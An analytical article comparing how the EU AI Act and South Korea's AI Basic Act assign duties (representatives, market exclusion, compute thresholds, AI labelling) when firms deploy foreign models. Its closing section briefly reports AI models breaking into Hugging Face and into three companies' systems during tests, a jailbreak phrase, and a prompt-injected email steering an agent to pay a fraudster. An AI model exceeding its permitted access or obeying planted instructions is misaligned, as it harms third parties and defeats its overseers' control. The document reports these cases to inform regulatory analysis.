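A model provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a written mandate, which the representative must show to the AI Office on request.

According to an online guide to Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It keeps copies of the documents for ten years, answers the AI Office's requests for information and helps with investigations. The representative works for the provider, but if it discovers or suspects that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

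Even a ten-person laboratory in Canada with one paying API customer in Belgium needs a representative, unless it qualifies for the open-source exception. That exception does not cover systemic-risk models, and it depends on the licence terms. The Commission expects a developer to let anyone interested obtain the model freely. The developer may verify users' identities for security reasons but must not unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country of origin. A developer that refuses to license its model to Europeans would therefore struggle to claim the exception if the model reached the EU anyway.

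Korean developers face the same requirement when they offer models in Europe. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports what Korean experts expected to change when the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers took effect in August 2026. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, expected little immediate effect because Korean companies had been preparing for some time. An executive at a Korean AI company expected higher compliance costs for firms planning to expand abroad.

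### How a developer can exclude the EU market

A developer may never have offered its model in the EU, yet find it there inside another company's product. The Commission's guidelines deal with this case in three steps:

1. The developer first makes the model available to another firm outside the EU.
2. That firm builds the model into a system and places the system on the EU market, or puts it into service there. The Commission then treats the model as placed on the market too.
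3. The developer is the model's provider, unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the firm that built the system is the provider.

The exclusion must cover both distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use in systems that other firms intend to sell there. It also seems to help only a developer that has not offered the model in the EU itself. If the US developer already sells API access in Germany, it has placed the model on the EU market and is its provider, even if its contract with the Korean firm forbids sales to Europe.

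A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification, but the guidelines set no similar limit for a firm that integrates an excluded model. If the Korean firm sold an assistant built on such a model in Europe, it would have to document an architecture it did not design and summarise training data it had never seen. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the firm would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. As a company from outside the EU, it would normally need its own authorised representative. The developer would have no duty under the Act to help, because it had stayed out of the EU market.

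In practice, this rule comes close to a ban on using excluded models in products for the EU. The Commission says it wants all general-purpose models used in the Union to comply with the Act. Without the rule, a developer could avoid the model duties by adding one sentence to its licence, even while its model circulated in Europe.

The legal basis is open to challenge, however, because Article 3 requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and a firm that licenses a finished model has done neither. The Commission can argue that its reading serves the purpose of the Act, but its guidelines are not binding, and a court might follow the wording of the definition instead.

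### Testing the rule on Meta's Llama licence

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under its own licence. Under its acceptable use policy for Llama 4, Meta does not license multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

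At first sight, this looks like an exclusion of the EU market. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the clause "only restricts the rights granted to EU based companies and individuals". It gives the same explanation for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and 3.3. Applied to the running example, Meta's answers produce these results:

| Activity | Does Meta allow it? |
|---|---|
| The German firm builds an assistant on a multimodal Llama model | No |
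| The Korean firm builds one and sells it in the EU | Yes |
| The Korean firm's own developers work on it from an office in Berlin | Yes |
| The Korean firm's German subsidiary helps to develop or distribute it | No |
| A customer in Germany uses the Korean firm's assistant | Yes |

Meta has therefore excluded a group of licensees but not the EU market. Because it expressly allows the Korean firm to sell a Llama-based product in Europe, it has not ruled out distribution and use there in the way the Commission requires. When the Korean assistant went on sale in the EU, Meta would remain the model's provider and the Korean firm would be responsible only for the system.

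If the German firm ignored the clause and built a product on Llama 4, it would be using the model without a licence. But it would probably not become the model's provider, because Meta would already have that role once the model had reached the EU in someone else's product. The clause bars European firms from building on the model, but it does not free Meta from the model duties. It also makes the open-source exception hard for Meta to claim for these models, since their licence depends on where the user is.

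A licence from the Chinese company Tencent comes much closer to what the Commission has in mind. Tencent (2025) released its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 under an agreement that opens with a statement in capital letters that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The licence covers only a defined territory, regardless of where the licensee has its headquarters. If a firm sold an app in Europe that used this model, Tencent would have a good argument that the firm was the provider. That would matter only if the model counted as general-purpose, as some image generators do.

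Meta has since released an open-weight model without the Llama restriction. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the multimodal model, which has 30 billion parameters and is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not distinguish between countries. The German firm can build on that model, and Meta may qualify for the open-source exception if it meets the other conditions.

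### Effects on the Korean market

Article 4 of the Korean Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, even if the developer has placed nothing on the market. *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), by a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, explains that a company cannot escape the Act by keeping its servers and offices outside Korea. Offering a service in Korean or earning revenue from users in Korea can be enough for the Act to apply.

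This test is broad, but it is unclear whether it covers a developer further up the supply chain. Suppose the US developer sells API access to a company in Singapore, whose app becomes popular in Seoul. The developer's work has clearly affected Korean users in the everyday sense, but Article 4 does not specify how direct the effect must be, and the developer could argue that the Singapore company caused it. The EU guidelines answer the equivalent question with the three steps above.

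South Korea also has no counterpart to the EU rule that makes the integrating firm responsible for an excluded model. If a Korean firm built an assistant on a frontier language model whose licence, like Tencent's, does not apply in South Korea, the firm would be a use operator, and MSIT's guideline assigns the frontier safety duties to the developer. The developer could reply that it had never provided the model in Korea and had tried to keep it out. Unless the Korean firm had substantially modified the model, MSIT would have to pursue a reluctant foreign developer or ask a court to apply Article 32 to the Korean firm, contrary to MSIT's own guideline.

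### The Korean domestic representative

Article 36 requires some foreign AI business operators to appoint a domestic representative. It applies to operators with no address or business office in Korea that meet at least one of four tests in Article 29 of the Enforcement Decree:

- total sales of at least KRW 1 trillion (about USD 662 million) in the previous year;
- sales of AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about USD 6.6 million) in the previous year;
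- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order from MSIT.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration. Operators convert foreign sales into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a change in the exchange rate alone can push a company over a sales threshold, as 이 points out.

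The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of the operator's frontier safety measures to MSIT, asks the ministry to confirm whether the operator's AI is high-impact, and supports the operator's safety measures for high-impact AI. The last task includes checking that the relevant documents are accurate and up to date.

A person or company with an address or office in Korea can serve as representative. Korean nationality is not required, but according to the government's help desk, the representative should be able to communicate fluently in Korean. The operator has to send the representative's name, address, phone number and email address to MSIT in an official letter and publish them online.

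If the representative breaks the law while performing these tasks, Article 36 treats the breach as the operator's own. A foreign developer is therefore responsible for a late or inaccurate submission by a local law firm acting as its representative.

Korea's fine for failing to appoint a representative is KRW 20 million (about USD 13,000), whether the breach is the first or a repeat. This is very little for most of the companies concerned, equal to 0.2% of the AI sales threshold that triggers the duty, or 0.002% of the total sales threshold. MSIT is also holding off on most fines during 2026. In the EU, the Commission can enforce the equivalent duty with its much larger fines for model providers.

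### Frontier developers without a representative

The tests for appointing a representative mostly measure the size of a business, while Article 32 depends on training compute, the technology and its potential effects. A foreign developer can therefore owe frontier safety duties without having to appoint a representative in Korea. The reverse is also possible, as these four examples show. None of the companies has an office in Korea or has been fined before.

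| Foreign company | Frontier safety duties? | Domestic representative? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, KRW 4 billion in AI sales and 200,000 daily Korean users | Yes, if the model meets the other two conditions | No |
| A laboratory that gives away the weights of a similar model and has no sales | Probably, on the same conditions | No |
| A software group with KRW 3 trillion in total sales and one small AI product in Korea | No | Yes |
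| A chatbot company using another developer's model, with two million daily Korean users | No, under MSIT's guideline | Yes |

The first two laboratories are realistic, because investors can pay for a very large training run before a company has sold much. The tests are also based mainly on figures from the previous year. A developer that launched a service in January might not have to appoint a representative until the following year, even if several million Koreans were using it by March.

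Open-weight developers are especially likely to fall into the gap, because they may earn nothing from the model and have no record of who uses it. The user test is also hard to apply to developers that sell API access. If a million people a day use the Korean firm's assistant, they are clearly that firm's users, but it is uncertain whether they are also the US developer's. The ordinary meaning of "user" suggests they are not, because they receive the service from the Korean firm.

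Without a representative, the developer would still have to submit the results of its safety measures to MSIT, but the ministry would have no designated local contact if the developer failed to do so. The fourth test does little to help, because it applies only after MSIT has investigated a company, issued an order and fined it for disobeying, and a local contact would have been most useful earlier.

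By contrast, the third company must appoint a representative who may have nothing to do. All three of the representative's tasks concern frontier or high-impact AI, and a software group with neither would have no results to submit and no high-impact measures to support. The EU avoids both mismatches because its duty to appoint a representative depends on the model. Its open-source exception exempts some providers from that duty, but never the provider of a systemic-risk model.

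### Which companies have notified MSIT

More than six months after the Korean Act took effect, Anthropic was the only company to have both appointed a representative and completed its notification. ZDNet Korea reported on 7 August 2026 that Google had filed an application and was supplying further information, while OpenAI and others had not finished. No second completed notification appears to have been publicly announced by early December.

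An MSIT official told the news site that a company may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary. The official said it matters more who operates the service, and if the headquarters abroad operates it, the government needs a formal link to the headquarters. This fits the wording of Article 36 reasonably well, because a subsidiary is a separate company and its Seoul address is not necessarily the operator's. The argument would be weaker if the foreign company had its own branch in Korea, which would more naturally count as its business office.

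Industry sources told ZDNet Korea that existing contacts with the government may explain the delay, because companies already in regular talks with MSIT saw no urgency in filing a form. OpenAI, for example, signed a cooperation agreement with MSIT in October 2025. In June 2026 it signed another with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, covering the safety of frontier AI and of AI in high-risk fields, as 박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*.

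MSIT says informal contact does not replace notification. A registered representative gives both users and officials a contact they can look up, while informal contact helps only the ministry. Informal contact also depends on the company's goodwill, which is likely to be weakest when the two sides disagree about a safety incident. MSIT planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 to ask about the delays and press them to file.

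Some companies may also have been waiting to see whether the rules would change. In May 2026, Jo In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other members of the National Assembly proposed an amendment that would:

- make it compulsory to notify changes of representative;
- give priority to a company's Korean subsidiary as its representative;
- require a named member of staff and a permanent channel of communication.

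South Korea's privacy law has had a similar rule on subsidiaries since October 2025. Before it took effect, the privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another company to represent them, and recommended that they use their subsidiaries instead. A subsidiary has more to lose than an outside law firm if the relationship with the government breaks down. But it may be mainly a sales office that knows no more than a law firm about how the parent company trains and tests its models.

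The National Information Society Agency, a public body, has also commissioned a study of how the system should work, including who should have to appoint a representative and what the representative should do. The study will compare South Korea's other laws on representatives with rules in the EU, the United States and China. It could recommend closing the gap for frontier developers with a fifth test, which would require any foreign operator with duties under Article 32 to appoint a representative regardless of its sales. The changes that ZDNet Korea lists from Jo's bill concern who the representative should be and how the ministry can contact it, so they would still not require a small foreign laboratory with a frontier model to appoint one.

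## Who owes what when a Korean or European firm deploys a foreign model?

When a firm builds on a foreign model, the foreign developer is usually responsible for the frontier risks, and the local firm is responsible to its own customers. This division is less reliable when the developer is out of reach, the firm has altered the model, or the product is sold in another jurisdiction. The four cases below cover a product built through an API, a product built on downloaded weights, an assistant a company buys for its staff, and a Korean product sold in Europe. Each also involves a duty to tell people about AI, under Article 31 in Korea and Article 50 in the EU.

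### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides its duties between the provider of a system and the deployer. If the system interacts with people, the provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. If the system generates text, images, audio or video, the provider must also mark the output in a way that machines can detect. The deployer must disclose deepfakes. It must also disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the same as for breaching the model rules.

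Article 50 imposes no duties on model providers as such. But according to recital 133, a developer can build the marking technique into the model, which makes compliance easier for the firms that use it.

In Korea, Article 31 requires AI business operators in general to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to indicate when generative AI produced the output. If people could mistake a sound, image or video for a real one, the operator must make its origin clear to users, although the rule is more flexible for artistic works. According to Shin & Kim, these duties fall on the last operator in the chain, which provides the product or service to users.

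The Enforcement Decree lets operators give the advance notice in several ways. Park lists packaging, terms of use, manuals, on-screen text and notices in shops as acceptable. For a chat service, an opening message or a permanent AI logo is enough to label the conversation. The rules are stricter once content leaves the service, as Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* explains. If a customer downloads a report, the file needs a label, for example in its header or metadata. An invisible label must come with at least one visible or audible notice, and a deepfake normally needs a label that people can see or hear.

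Park objects that Article 31 often requires operators to inform people who already know they are using AI, while the people synthetic content might deceive are usually not those users. MSIT's stricter rule for exported content partly addresses this objection because the label stays with the file.

### Case 1: a chat product built through a US developer's API

Suppose the US developer's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and meets Korea's other two conditions for frontier AI. The Korean and German firms each write a system prompt, connect a search tool and sell the resulting assistant in their home markets, without doing any training themselves.

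In Korea, MSIT's guideline assigns the frontier safety duties to the US developer, as does the ministry's draft notice on Article 32. According to the Business Software Alliance's comments on the draft (BSA, 2026), the duties would fall on the developer of a covered AI and on any operator whose "substantial modification" causes an AI to become covered. The Korean firm did not develop the model, and the model was already above the threshold before the firm started using it. The draft does not define a substantial modification, but adding a system prompt and a search tool seems well short of one.

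Unlike the guideline, the notice would be binding, so it would put the Korean firm in a safer position, although a court could still ask whether the Act lets the minister choose who owes the duties. BSA also complains that the draft does not make clear whether the duties apply to models or systems, which matters because the Korean firm supplies a system but no model.

The Korean firm has transparency duties to tell customers that the assistant uses generative AI and to label the files they export. The US developer may have a duty too, because Article 31(2) covers operators that provide generative AI as well as those that provide products using it. In Shin & Kim's example from the film industry, both the developer of the AI and the firm that adapts it must comply. If the developer's only customer is the Korean firm, a statement in the API contract should be enough for the advance notice.

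MSIT would probably contact the Korean firm first about a missing label. It would ask the US developer for the frontier safety documents, through its domestic representative if it has one. Responsibility for a safety incident is harder to assign. Suppose the Korean firm finds in its logs on a Friday evening that the assistant has helped a customer disable alarms at a water treatment plant. The developer must report to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of the incident, but it may not learn of it until the Korean firm writes to it on Monday.

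BSA points out in its comments that the draft does not make clear which company in the supply chain must report, or whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred, or confirms it. BSA wants the period to start only at confirmation, which would give companies time to investigate but could reward them for investigating slowly. For now, the Korean firm would be wise to agree on a reporting deadline with the developer and keep its own record of when it passed on news of an incident.

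The German firm's position is clearer because the AI Act itself assigns the duties. As the model's provider, the US developer owes the duties in Articles 53 and 55, unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. The German firm provides the system, so it must tell people they are talking to AI and mark the output. A national authority would normally contact the German firm about the assistant, while the AI Office would contact the US developer about the model.

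The problem with incident reporting exists in Germany too. For AI systems, the EU requires incident reports only if the system is high-risk, so the German firm has no duty to report what its general assistant did. The US developer must track and report serious incidents involving its model, but it will learn of some only if the German firm tells it.

Marking text is technically awkward for both firms. One of the best tools, and a common one, is a watermark made by biasing the model slightly towards certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect later. Only whoever runs the model can do this. The law makes the German firm responsible for the marking, but the firm receives finished text through the US developer's API. It can add metadata to a file, but it cannot put a watermark in the words unless the developer offers one.

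### What the firm can demand from the developer

Under Article 53(1)(b), the US developer must give the German firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet its own duties. The European Commission expects the developer to provide this documentation proactively. It should cover:

- the model's intended tasks and the developer's acceptable use policy;
- its architecture, parameters, and input and output formats;
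- instructions for integrating it, including the infrastructure and tools it needs;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them.

The training compute belongs in the technical file for the AI Office. The German firm therefore has no clear right to the figure it would need to apply the one-third test for modified models.

The Code of Practice combines the two sets of information in a Model Documentation Form, which marks each entry as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. A developer that signs the transparency chapter also promises to answer downstream providers' requests for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. A developer that has not signed still owes the information under Article 53, but has not made this promise about timing.

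If the developer refuses, the German firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The firm must identify the developer's contact point, describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks the developer has broken and explain why. The complaint may prompt the AI Office to demand documents or open a case, but it does not entitle the firm to the missing information. A small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier that can close its account.

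Korean law gives the Korean firm much less, because the developer has to try to cooperate with requests for material only for high-impact AI. Under MSIT's operator-duty guideline, a developer of high-impact AI should pass on information including how the AI works, the characteristics of its data, its limits, possible malfunctions and how to respond to them. The guideline suggests API documents, guidebooks and workshops for business customers. The developer can decide how much of its training data overview to share.

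A general chat assistant is normally outside these high-impact rules. The Korean firm can still use the guideline as a checklist when it negotiates with the US developer, but the developer can refuse its requests without violating the guideline.

| What the downstream firm needs | In the EU | In Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities and limits | A right under Article 53, with an exemption for some open-source models | The developer must try to cooperate, but only for high-impact AI |
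| Information about training data | Type, origin and curation methods | The developer decides what to share |
| The amount of training compute | Goes to the AI Office on request, with no clear right for the firm | No specific right |
| Warning before the model changes | Documentation must stay up to date, but Article 53 sets no notice period | The guideline encourages developers of high-impact AI to share important updates |
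| News of incidents at other customers | The developer reports to authorities, with no general duty to tell the firm | The developer reports to MSIT, with no general duty to tell the firm |

### What contracts can and cannot do

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. The most useful terms for the Korean firm would set a notice period before the developer replaces the model, require each side to report incidents quickly, and give the firm access to safety test results or at least a summary. If the firm also sells in Europe, it needs to know whether the developer has excluded the EU market.

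But developers usually write the terms. The Korean law firm Hwawoo (2024) observed that OpenAI and other companies tended to offer generative AI through web APIs instead of releasing their models, and warned that firms using these APIs could face a range of legal issues. The developer can enforce its terms by cutting off API access, while the customer's main remedy may be to switch suppliers. Switching is a realistic threat if the product needs only a system prompt and a few tools, but less so if it depends on a particular model's behaviour.

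Published licence terms already pass some duties to the firms that deploy a model. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 requires firms to tell end users about known dangers of their AI systems and forbids firms from presenting the model's output as human work. These terms resemble Article 31 of Korea's AI Basic Act and Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but they apply wherever the licence does, and Meta, rather than a regulator, enforces them. A firm could meet the terms with a general warning and still break Article 50 by failing to add a machine-readable mark.

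A contract cannot move a regulatory duty from one company to another. If the US developer's terms made the German firm responsible for "all compliance with the AI Act", the AI Office could still fine the developer for breaking Article 55. At most, the developer might use the contract to claim the cost back from the German firm. The Korean firm likewise remains responsible for telling its customers about its use of AI, even if the developer has promised to supply the labels.

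EU law will require more from contracts once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. If the German firm turned its assistant into a hiring tool, Article 25 would require the firm and the supplier of its AI components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm needs. The article exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

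### Case 2: Chinese open weights and an absent developer

In the second case, the Korean and German firms each download the weights of a Chinese model and fine-tune it lightly on customer-service conversations. The developer has no office or representative in Korea or the EU. The firms run the model on their own servers, so the developer cannot monitor their products or switch them off.

Each firm first has to find out whether the model counts as frontier AI. The formula C ≈ 6 · P · D can mislead here, because many large open-weight models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the formula, P should then be the number of active parameters. Take a model with one trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

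6 · (4 × 10^10) · (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Mistakenly using all one trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and Korean thresholds. The correct estimate, which counts only active parameters, is below both. A firm that relies on a model card therefore needs the active parameter count and the number of training tokens, as well as the total parameter count.

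Suppose the correct estimate of the Chinese model's training compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and each firm adds 2 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is 0.05% of the original compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold, so the German firm does not become the model's provider. The total is well below Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

In Korea, nobody would then owe the frontier safety duties. In the EU, the Chinese developer would owe them even if it used an open-source licence, because its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and people there can download it. If the developer had clearly excluded the EU, the German firm could become the provider instead, so that firm should read the licence before downloading the weights.

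The result in Korea changes if the original model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and meets the other two conditions. MSIT's guideline would still assign the duties to the Chinese developer, which may earn nothing in Korea and not have to appoint a representative. MSIT would probably start with the Korean firm because it is the only company in the chain the ministry can easily visit.

The Korean firm might owe more than answers, depending on how MSIT treats the fine-tuning. According to BSA, the draft notice places the duties on a firm that modifies an AI if the change causes the AI to become covered. This model was already covered, so light fine-tuning would not trigger the duties. But full fine-tuning would exceed the guideline's threshold of a third of the parameters, so training a small add-on would be safer for the firm.

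Under the draft notice, a firm whose training pushes a model over the compute threshold would owe every duty in Article 32, while the original developer would owe none. According to BSA, the notice would count all computation related to learning, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but let operators exclude work that did not substantially improve performance. BSA objects that the firm would have to assess risks from training data and design decisions it had never seen, and asks MSIT to limit the firm's duties to risks from its own changes. That limit is reasonable for documentation, but the firm should still have to test the finished model.

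The documentation rules work badly in this case. Because the Chinese model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the German firm is legally entitled to the information the developer must give downstream providers, but that right may be of little use in practice against a developer with no presence in the EU. If the model had taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and had a genuinely open licence, the developer would have been exempt, and the German firm would have had to rely on whatever the developer had published. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 also supply the work "as is", without warranties, so the firm cannot expect support under the licence.

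The German firm could complain to the AI Office, which can fine the developer or require it to withdraw the model from the EU market. A withdrawal might hurt the German firm more than the developer. The repository could stop offering the weights in Europe, but the order's effect on copies that firms had already downloaded is uncertain, because the Commission's powers are aimed at the model's provider. The German firm would at least have a strong commercial reason to find a replacement.

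For high-impact AI, MSIT's guideline advises firms that use open models to plan how to switch to another model quickly, record the exact version they use, and assign staff to watch for licence changes. A firm that does not know the details of the training data should record the general type of source, such as public data or data licensed from a third party. The guideline also recommends warning users about limitations such as weak Korean or a lack of recent information. This is sensible advice for an ordinary chat assistant too, but it does not give the firm access to safety tests that the developer never published.

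The transparency duties are the same as in the first case. The Korean firm has to notify its users and label exported content, and the German firm has to inform people and mark the output. Running the model themselves lets the firms add a watermark while the model generates the text, but they have no supplier to share the work, so they are the natural first contact for both MSIT and the German authority.

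### Case 3: an assistant for a company's own staff

In the third case, a Korean manufacturer and a German manufacturer each buy the assistant described in the first case for their office staff. They do not offer it to customers or change how it works.

When either manufacturer buys the assistant, the US developer, not the manufacturer, remains responsible for the model's frontier safety under MSIT's guideline in Korea and the AI Act in the EU. The German manufacturer is a deployer, while MSIT treats the Korean one as a user with no duties of its own under the Korean Act.

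The vendor has to tell the Korean manufacturer that the assistant uses AI, and it can do so in the contract. The purchasing department may then be the only part of the company to receive the notice, though in practice most employees will see a logo or already know what they are using. In the EU, Article 50 protects the people who interact with the system, so the vendor must design the assistant to inform the staff themselves, unless it is obvious that they are using AI.

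The difference is greater when the manufacturers publish something. Suppose each uses an AI video tool to make its chief executive appear to give a speech in fluent Japanese. The German manufacturer must disclose that the video is a deepfake, but the Korean manufacturer has no such duty because it is only a user. The operator that supplied the tool must label the output, but Shin & Kim note that the Act provides no basis for directly punishing a user who removes the label.

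The German company will have more duties if it uses high-risk AI at work. From December 2027, it will have to inform workers before using such a system on them. That rule would cover software that evaluates staff performance, but not an assistant that only drafts emails.

MSIT would normally contact the vendor about the assistant and would have little reason to contact the Korean manufacturer. A German authority could contact the vendor about how the assistant informs people, or the manufacturer about an undisclosed deepfake. The German answer is fairly certain because the AI Act gives deployers their own duties. The Korean answer depends on MSIT's narrow definition of a use operator, which a court might reject.

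Even under the narrow definition, the Korean manufacturer would become an operator if it put the assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. It would then be using another company's AI to provide an AI service, and would have to tell customers about it. The legal position is less clear when a corporate group shares an assistant. A parent company that runs one for 20 subsidiaries could argue that it only uses AI internally, but each subsidiary is a separate legal person and arguably receives a service. The parent could easily deal with much of the risk by putting a notice on the login screen.

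### Case 4: the Korean assistant goes on sale in Europe

In the last case, the Korean firm starts selling its API-based assistant to customers in Germany and France. It is a use operator in Korea but becomes the provider of a system in the EU. The law firm Cooley warns that the Korean categories do not correspond to the EU's "provider" and "deployer".

When a Korean firm deploys a US developer's model in the EU, the developer remains responsible for the model unless it has kept the model out of the EU market. In that case, the Korean firm could become the model's provider. Before launching in Europe, the firm should ask the developer to confirm in writing that its terms allow the model to be distributed and used there.

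The Korean firm cannot assume the labels it uses in Korea meet Article 50. In Korea, a visible label on a downloaded image is enough, and a permanent logo can suffice for text that stays inside the chat window. Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark on generated content and makes no general exception for content inside a service. A product with a clear opening notice, machine-readable marks on all output and visible labels on exported files would come close to satisfying both laws. Deepfakes would still need a visible or audible label for Korea, and the firm's European business customers would themselves have to disclose any they publish.

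As the provider of an ordinary chat assistant, the Korean firm does not need an authorised representative in the EU, because among AI systems only high-risk ones require one. A national authority might therefore have to contact the firm in Seoul or start with a European reseller. The assistant is on sale in more than one country, so it is hard to predict which country's authority would act first.

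Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) announced a Korean guide to the EU Code of Practice, intended to reduce uncertainty for companies entering the European market. The institute explains that the transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Korean firm in this case has no model of its own, so it would use the guide mainly to learn what to expect from the US developer. The translators, Chio, Song and colleagues, caution in *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the English original prevails if the two versions differ.

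The Korean AI executive who expected European expansion to raise compliance costs also told 이 and 남 that the government should support a regulatory sandbox where firms could develop and test AI systems. A sandbox could help the Korean firm test its notices and labels before launch, but it would not give the firm access to the US developer's training records or safety tests.

The reverse case, in which the German firm sells its assistant in Korea, is simpler in some respects. The firm would become a use operator and owe the Article 31 duties to its Korean users. MSIT's guideline would leave the frontier duties with the US developer. If the firm did not have to appoint a domestic representative, MSIT might have to contact it in Germany about a missing label.

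### Who answers in each case

In the table, *statute* means the Act or its decree largely settles the answer, *guidance* means the answer depends on a non-binding guideline, and *inference* means the answer is inferred from the company's role and what the regulator can reach. The first contact listed is for a problem with the product. The table assumes that the model in cases 1, 3 and 4 meets all of Korea's conditions for frontier AI, and that no provider has rebutted the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

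| Case | Frontier safety duties | Duty to tell people about AI | Likely first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. API product in Korea | US developer (guidance) | Korean firm (statute) | Korean firm (inference) |
| 1. API product in the EU | US developer (statute) | German firm (statute) | German firm (inference) |
| 2. Chinese weights in Korea, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody (statute) | Korean firm (statute) | Korean firm (inference) |
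| 2. Chinese weights in Korea, above 10^26 FLOP | Chinese developer, if the fine-tuning is not substantial (guidance) | Korean firm (statute) | Korean firm (inference) |
| 2. Chinese weights in the EU, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Chinese developer, unless it excluded the EU (guidance) | German firm (statute) | German firm (inference) |
| 3. Staff assistant in Korea | US developer (guidance) | Vendor (guidance) | Vendor (inference) |
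| 3. Staff assistant in the EU | US developer (statute) | Vendor, and the employer for deepfakes and some published text (statute) | Vendor (inference) |
| 4. Korean product sold in the EU | US developer, unless it excluded the EU (guidance) | Korean firm (statute) | Korean firm or its European reseller (inference) |
| 4. German product sold in Korea | US developer (guidance) | German firm (statute) | German firm or its representative (inference) |

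## Does it matter whether a law regulates the model or the system?

In most of the cases above, the frontier safety duties fall on the US developer in both jurisdictions, although one law regulates models and the other regulates systems. The choice matters more when the danger comes from how a firm combines or runs its models, or when the developer has not released the model at all.

### Why regulate the model?

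Suppose 3,000 firms build products on the US developer's model, and a tester finds a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training. If the duty applies to the model, the developer can retrain it once and fix every product that uses the API. If the duty applies to the products, each firm has to deal with the fault separately, though most can do little more than filter out the phrase, and the regulator has to check all 3,000 fixes.

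The developer also has evidence nobody else has, because a model's behaviour forms during training, in intermediate versions customers never see. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Zhang Ying, 2026), safety experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue, which fixed the behaviour in the model's weights. If that account is right, the time to act was in May, when only the developer could have done so.

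But the developer cannot try out every database, payment service and email account that 3,000 firms might connect to its model.

### Why regulate the system?

Suppose the German firm lets its assistant look up customers' orders, while a competitor lets the same model issue refunds and change delivery addresses. A fraudster sends both companies an email with hidden instructions for the AI. The German firm's assistant might give a wrong answer, but the competitor's might send money to the fraudster. Both products use the same weights, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the permissions each company granted.

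The competitor can reduce this risk without changing the model, for example by capping refunds at €50 and requiring staff to approve new addresses. The US developer may not know that the product can issue refunds.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes one of the 2026 testing incidents, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test at Google. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Its skill came from training, but it could use that skill on real companies only because the test setup let it reach them.

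A duty on the system therefore suits limits that the firm sets itself better than abilities that came from training.

### Agents built from several models

An AI agent often uses more than one model. Suppose the Korean firm builds a purchasing agent in which one model plans the work, a second reads web pages, a third writes code and a fourth checks the results. Each model comes from a different developer and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

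In the EU, each model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, so each developer has to assess its own model. In Korea, none of the suppliers' models reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold. But if Article 32 applies to the whole product, its "cumulative computation for learning" could be the sum for all four models, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the Korean firm's agent above the threshold.

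The EU does not add up the compute of separate models in this way. If each of the four had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 2.4 × 10^25, but the law would not presume that any of them posed systemic risk.

Neither method measures what the agent can do. Four similar models may be little more capable than one, so adding up their compute can exaggerate the risk. A single model connected to good hacking tools may be more dangerous than all four without them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this objection to model-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that the abilities and risks of powerful AI increasingly come from the software around the models and the computing power used to run them.

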